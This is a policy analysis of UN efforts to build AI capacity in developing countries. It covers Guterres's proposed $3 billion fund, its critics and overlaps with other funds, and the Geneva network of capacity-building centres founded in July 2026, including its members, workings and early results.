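The United States would be an obvious donor, but its government is suspicious of UN work on AI. In September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The same week, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's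 *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Neither man was talking about the fund, and a voluntary fund for training and computers would not control anybody's AI. But the Advisory Body also wanted the fund to encourage common templates for governing data and models, which American officials could reasonably call a step towards global governance. A fund that paid only for skills and equipment would be easier to defend in Washington, though it would give up one of the Advisory Body's aims.

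Cost is the more general objection. Guterres acknowledged that governments are short of money but called it short-sighted to cut back on AI, and presented the spending as an investment that would open new markets. This argument is not very persuasive for a company, since he also argued that returns in the poorest countries are too low to attract private capital, and any market that did develop would be open to competitors who had given nothing. It is a better argument for public money, because governments can pay for benefits that no single company could capture.

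A donor with a fixed aid budget has to weigh the AI fund against other uses of the money. The Global Fund, which Guterres took as his model, sought $18 billion from donors in November 2025 and fell well short. Guterres did not try to show that money spent on AI capacity would do more good than the same amount spent on malaria.

### Would it duplicate other funds?

The UN already has a Joint SDG Fund, which supports its development goals and has a section for digital projects, and a Digital Cooperation Fund, launched in 2023. In its annual report, the Digital Cooperation Fund (2026) says its plans for 2026 include supporting the scientific panel and the global dialogue, spreading digital public infrastructure and promoting open-source software. These plans overlap with the proposed fund in subject but fall far short of equipping dozens of countries with computers and trained staff.

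Much larger sums have been announced elsewhere. In 2025 an AI summit in Rwanda resolved to create a $60 billion fund for Africa, and the European Union launched a €200 billion investment programme. Guterres warned that new funds could compete with one another and duplicate staff and expertise.

He gave two main answers. First, he argued, as the Advisory Body had, that no existing global fund had the scale and mandate for the job. The UN's existing funds struggle to raise private money, have little AI expertise and can't always pay organisations outside the UN. Second, even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries in other regions might get nothing from the recent announcements, several of which had no clear source of money.

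The second answer is better. The first is right that existing UN funds are inadequate as they stand, but governments could hire AI specialists for one of them and change its rules on whom it may pay. That would probably be quicker than setting up a new fund, and it would fit the Compact's request for something complementary. A separate fund would make more sense if large donors insisted on their own steering committee.

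### Where the fund stands

At the September 2025 launch of the UN's global dialogue on AI, Guterres named policy, science and capacity as the three pillars of the UN's work (*Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*). By then the Assembly had created the dialogue for policy and the panel for science, but for capacity it had only the financing report.

In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, delivered in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, the top of his earlier range. He said this was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true of the very largest companies. He also said the General Assembly had "encouraged" him to call for the fund, a generous reading of paragraph 63, in which governments asked only for options.

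On 6 July, Guterres told governments in Geneva that he would "shortly submit" recommendations for the fund to the Assembly (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He contrasted nearly half a trillion dollars of private investment in AI infrastructure the year before with public spending on AI capacity in developing countries, which he called "a rounding error". Eleven days later in Shanghai, he was still promising the recommendations "soon", according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

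The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, used its statement to the Geneva meeting, *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), to urge participants to establish the fund as a way to finance AI infrastructure.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of the recommendations, an Assembly decision to create the fund or a pledge to it. A document may have gone to the Assembly with little publicity. But *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a story by the UN's news service republished by allAfrica, still described the fund as something Guterres "has proposed" when he spoke at the Bridgetown summit on 23 November. Xinhua reported that he also urged governments at the summit to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks; the fund has no comparable deadline.

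Guterres leaves office at the end of December. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls this a critical moment for AI governance and argues that the choice of his successor matters a great deal. The choice is especially important for the fund, because Guterres has been its main advocate and his successor has no obligation to keep asking for the $3 billion.

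## The network founded in Geneva in 2026

Representatives of 12 countries and the African Union signed up to the Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building (the Geneva network) in Geneva on 5 July 2026. The network could start without the donors and the decision by governments that the fund needs, because a government only had to put forward a university or institute it already had.

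### From invitation to signature

A year earlier, in paragraph 62 of the United Nations financing report, Guterres had invited member states to consider creating centres for exchange and cooperation and offering them to a network that the UN would support.

Saudi Arabia and Kenya took this up at the General Assembly on 23 September 2025. Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* (2025) reports that the two countries, along with China, India, Kazakhstan and Trinidad, agreed to explore setting up centres. They also asked for help from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), the Secretariat office for technology policy. Cisco, Oracle and the online WorldQuant University offered training.

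The first workshop took place in Chennai on 28 November, according to IIT Madras' *Inaugural Workshop of UN-supported Network of AI Capacity Building Centers* (2025). It lasted a day and produced the outline of a draft charter. In *Briefing on "Towards a Network for Inclusive AI Capacity Development"* (2025), India's UN ambassador, Parvathaneni, told other diplomats that the Secretariat could not build the network alone and that member states had to take the lead. He hoped to present the charter at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and expected some commitments of resources there.

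The centres met again in Dakar in late January, and about six of them adopted a cooperation framework. By the New Delhi session on 20 February, 14 countries had nominated institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). Its summary of the session records enthusiasm and new members but no pledge of money or computing hours.

In New Delhi, Seydina Moussa Ndiaye of Senegal, who had served on the Advisory Body, said that some countries would come to the UN's global dialogue without understanding the technology well enough to take part. He saw the network as the solution.

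Several members claim a leading role in founding the network. The Saudi newspaper Okaz credits Saudi Arabia and Kenya. Fudan University's announcement, *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), says that the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance led the preparations with institutions from Senegal, India and elsewhere. These accounts are compatible because Saudi Arabia and Kenya gathered the first governments, India and Senegal hosted the workshops, and Fudan's staff worked on the rules.

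### Who belongs

Fudan University lists the 13 parties that signed the framework at the ceremony. The list does not include four countries that had nominated centres by February.

| Region | Signed on 5 July 2026 | Nominated a centre by February but not named as signing |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Senegal, African Union | Rwanda, South Africa |
| Asia and the Middle East | Cambodia, China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam | none |
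| Europe | Germany | Slovakia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil | Trinidad and Tobago |

Published totals are higher. Fudan University counts members from 19 countries and organisations at the founding. Guterres said in a speech in Shanghai that over 20 countries had nominated centres by 17 July (*Secretary-General*, 2026).

The figures probably count different things. A country can nominate a centre before the centre joins, and a centre can join without sending anyone to Geneva to sign. If the four absent countries are members, the table accounts for 17 of the 19 members Fudan reports, and the university does not name the other two. The most reliable figure is the 13 that signed on the day.

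### How it works

Governments choose the centres. The day after the launch, the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG, 2026), a research institute in Berlin, announced that Germany's foreign ministry had nominated it. In New Delhi, Brazil's technology ambassador named two federal universities, so a country can apparently offer more than one institution. International organisations can join as well, since the African Union has signed.

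This gives governments more control than they would have had under Recommendation 4, which left the affiliation of nodes to a UN office. But a good research group has no obvious way to join if its government is uninterested or dislikes its work.

Members sign the cooperation framework. In their announcements, they mention no membership fee or minimum contribution, and many of the rules were unfinished when they signed. HIIG's *AI Capacity-Building* describes the network as "self-governed" and in an "early, constitutive phase", with its structures and decision-making procedures still to be built.

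Yao Xu, the secretary-general of Fudan's centre, ran the signing as a joint coordinator, so presumably at least one other person shares the role. It is less clear who runs the interim secretariat. Fudan's announcement could mean that its centre led the secretariat, or only that it led the planning for one. The second reading fits the Chinese slightly better, because the text gives the secretariat and the drafting of detailed rules as examples of mechanisms the centre helped to plan.

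ODET supports the members but does not govern them. It promoted the network and organised a briefing for diplomats. The centres also asked it to write the first draft of a blueprint for countries that want to build their own centre. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy who heads ODET, promised at the launch to support the network's main projects.

The network works mainly from a list of what each centre can give. Ndiaye called it an "offer sheet" in February, when members were still settling its form. By July it had become a "contribution list", according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026), which describes a meeting of members in Shanghai. Joseph Muliaro Wafula, who directs an AI centre at Kenya's Jomo Kenyatta University, said there that the list shows which resources members can provide, so that others can match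 them to their needs. Members were giving priority to Kenya and a few other places.

The list's usefulness depends on how detailed its entries are. The Malawian researchers who want to build a farming service could plan around an entry that offered 250 hours on an Nvidia A100 in March, which is enough for two attempts at their longer training job. If the entry offered only "computing support", they would have to negotiate everything from the start. Malawi is not among the named members, and the members have not explained whether teams from other countries may use the list.

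### Comparison with Recommendation 4

| | Recommendation 4 (2024) | Geneva network (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Regional spread | At least one or two centres per region | Centres on four continents, mostly in Africa and Asia |
| Shared compute | Agreed procedures for using machines elsewhere | Pooling and open compute intended; no amounts or procedure announced |
| Data | Training data for projects of public interest | Open data planned; early data sharing in Kenya |
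| Training of officials | One of three main purposes | Common courses planned; some members already train officials |
| Fellowships | Periods at a university or technology company | Academic exchanges planned; no common fellowship announced |
| Sandboxes | Time to test applications | None announced |
| Human rights | Built into the training of officials | General commitment to UN principles |
| Funding | Partly from the global fund | Members' own money and sponsors; no common budget announced |

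The network matches Recommendation 4 most closely in its regional spread. Ten of the 12 signatory countries are in Africa or Asia, and four (Cambodia, Ethiopia, Guinea and Senegal) are among the UN's least developed countries. The network began with an informal meeting, but its membership gives the people it is meant to help some say in running it.

Compute is the weakest part of the network. China, India, Germany, Saudi Arabia and Brazil all have large machines, but a centre can offer only those it controls or can borrow. HIIG studies the effects of the internet on society, and Fudan's centre specialises in AI governance. Both can teach useful things, but neither is an obvious source of GPUs. A government that wanted to share computing time would do better to nominate its national supercomputing centre, or to guarantee its nominee a set number of hours there.

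On human rights, Fudan University says only that UN norms will guide the members' work. HIIG plans to use talks, webinars and policy briefs to help civil society groups, mainly in sub-Saharan Africa, form their own positions on AI laws. It also trains local experts to assess how AI applications affect the common good. This resembles what the Advisory Body wanted, which was mainly training for public officials. A centre in another country could teach officials something quite different, and it is unclear whether anyone in the network would check.

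No common source of money has replaced the fund. Germany's development agency, GIZ, is paying for HIIG's part for ten months, from June 2026 through March 2027. That is long enough to help write the rules and run some webinars, but too short for a partner in Kenya to rely on when planning a two-year course.

Guterres has now sent the General Assembly his recommendations on the fund. In the report, which the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies lists as A/80/817, he asks the Assembly to take steps towards establishing the fund. Until governments do so and donors pay into it, the network has to rely on what its members can spare.

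Gill (2026), in *AI capacity building should put people and dignity first*, argues that nobody should judge the network by comparing its funding with the sums that investors spend on AI. He is right that the comparison is unfair, because universities can exchange teaching materials and advice cheaply, and the Malawian example suggests that a few hundred dollars of computing can achieve a lot. But even a small budget has to cover a salary, because someone must keep the contribution list up to date, answer requests and follow up with members who have not delivered.

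### Plans and results

Fudan University lists three lines of work for the members: a shared set of courses, wider use of open computing and open data facilities, and academic exchanges. Ndiaye added projects across several countries to the list. Gill wants the network to put people first in its first year, and to turn members' experience, such as building a data centre, into reusable guides. He also wants early applications with a clear benefit, such as disaster warnings and managing scarce water.

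The members had delivered much less by the Shanghai meeting on 17 July. They had a signed framework, a contribution list in early use and a joint statement to the UN's global dialogue that praised their own progress. None of these was yet a service that a researcher could apply for. The members' accounts from that month do not include figures for people trained through the network, GPU hours lent or data sets released. It is unclear what they have delivered since then, and five months is a short time for universities on four continents to agree on a course.

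Members have results from their own programmes. The largest they have described is Women Elevate, an online AI course from the International Center for AI Research and Ethics, a UNESCO-backed centre in Riyadh. The course takes 26 hours over five or six weeks and leads to a Microsoft certificate. Abdurrahman Habib, who leads the centre, told the New Delhi session that 6,000 women from 86 countries had taken it in the past year, that over 89 per cent of students finished, and that 29,000 had registered.

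The 6,000 are about a fifth of those who registered, so the 89 per cent must refer to women who got a place and started. Even so, 89 per cent would be remarkable, because most free online courses lose the great majority of their students. The centre also ran a version for public servants, which trained more than 300 women connected with Kenya's foreign ministry. Of the work members have reported, this is the closest to the training of officials in Recommendation 4. But the Riyadh centre started the programme before the network existed, and would presumably have run it anyway. To show that the network adds something, members would need an example of the contribution list bringing a course to a new country or enabling somebody to train a model on a borrowed machine.

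The members know that the work will be slow. At the Shanghai meeting, Chuor Porchourng, a researcher at the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology, listed a lack of infrastructure, cultural bias in training data and the difficulty of producing good local material quickly as obstacles. A shared course catalogue would not solve these problems.

Counting certificates would not show whether the network works either. According to UNIN, the UN's scientific panel found in November 2026 that compute, models and training numbers "tell only part of the story", and that countries also need institutions able to evaluate and govern AI. A better test might be whether a ministry that sent ten people on a course could afterwards assess a supplier's claims without outside help. That takes longer to measure, which may be difficult for a network whose sponsors pay for ten months at a time.

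### Other programmes

Several other organisations already teach AI skills to people in developing countries. The ITU launched its AI Skills Coalition in January 2025, aiming to train 10,000 people that year. On a site that gathers UN agencies' AI work, the ITU also lists courses for teachers and a course that trains police, prosecutors and judges to use language models and facial recognition in investigations. Training police in facial recognition shows why the Advisory Body wanted human rights in the curriculum.

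The UN University, a research and teaching arm of the UN, has a Global AI Network that brings together universities, companies, policymakers and civil society groups. The network's stated purposes are research, sharing knowledge and forming partnerships for education and training. As described, it is very similar to the Geneva network. The main difference is that governments nominate the Geneva network's centres, which may make it easier for the centres to train officials or get access to public data.

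China has two programmes of its own. In September 2024 it published an AI capacity-building plan that offers developing countries training and help with infrastructure. It released a progress report in October 2026, according to *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Li and Xie, 2026), a news story on a foreign ministry press conference. The ministry's spokesman described the report as a survey of two years of results and cases, but gave no figures. China also initiated the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that 29 countries agreed to establish on 16 July 2026, eleven days after the Geneva launch. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (AsiaOne, 2026).

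China proposed General Assembly resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted by consensus in July 2024, two months before the Advisory Body reported. The resolution encourages countries to cooperate on building AI capacity but provides no courses or computers of its own, so it supports the network without competing with it.

The duplication is worst in introductory courses. Another basic course from the Geneva network would add little unless it served a language or profession that the existing ones neglect. Members could put the ITU's courses on the contribution list and spend their time on scarcer resources. The network is most likely to complement the other programmes by matching computing time, local data and experienced engineers to the teams that need them. WAICO could become a serious rival here if it has money to spend, because a ministry with few AI specialists can't attend every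 organisation's meetings. The South Centre asked the global dialogue to make these overlapping efforts more coherent, but no organisation has the authority to force the programmes to divide up the work.

Many such programmes train people in short bursts, which is a weakness. In *推进人工智能能力建设国际合作*, a commentary in China's *People's Daily*, Wan (2026) argues that countries should move from short courses abroad to a regular supply of people trained at home. This is good advice for the Geneva network too, and a reason to favour ODET's blueprint for new centres over another round of webinars.

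### China and the United States

China has supported the network since the first meeting in New York. At the launch, Shen Jian, its deputy ambassador in Geneva, said China would help the network find more partners and called for more concrete, lasting cooperation, as Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026) reports. The next day, China's ambassador told the global dialogue that the UN should be the main channel for this work, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

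China's founding of WAICO is a little inconsistent with that position. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs has said that it expects WAICO and the UN dialogue to reinforce each other, and Guterres was friendly to WAICO in Shanghai, calling it the "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. They may be right, since a country can belong to both, as Brazil does. But China would have more influence in an organisation it initiated than in a network where India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya were also founders, so it may prefer to fund WAICO.

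Fudan's role also gives China some influence over the Geneva network. The university's centre helped design the rules and then hosted the Shanghai meeting, with Alibaba's cloud business as co-organiser. This is not improper, but Alibaba sells computing and publishes open models, so the members would be wise to agree on rules for corporate partners before one company's products become the default. The same concern applies to Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft.

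The United States does not appear to take part, as it is on neither the February list of nominating countries nor the July list of signatories. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) and HIIG both describe members from Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, which leaves out North America. This is a change of direction, because the Biden administration supported resolution 78/311 in 2024.

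The network cannot make rules for anyone, so the Trump administration's warning against a drift towards "global governance" is a weak objection to it. An American official could reply that the members issued a joint statement at a UN meeting on AI governance within days of forming the network, and that some of them plan to advise on legislation. Those activities are a reason to watch what the centres teach, and joining would be one way for the United States to influence it. So far, American companies have offered the network training, but their government has not joined.
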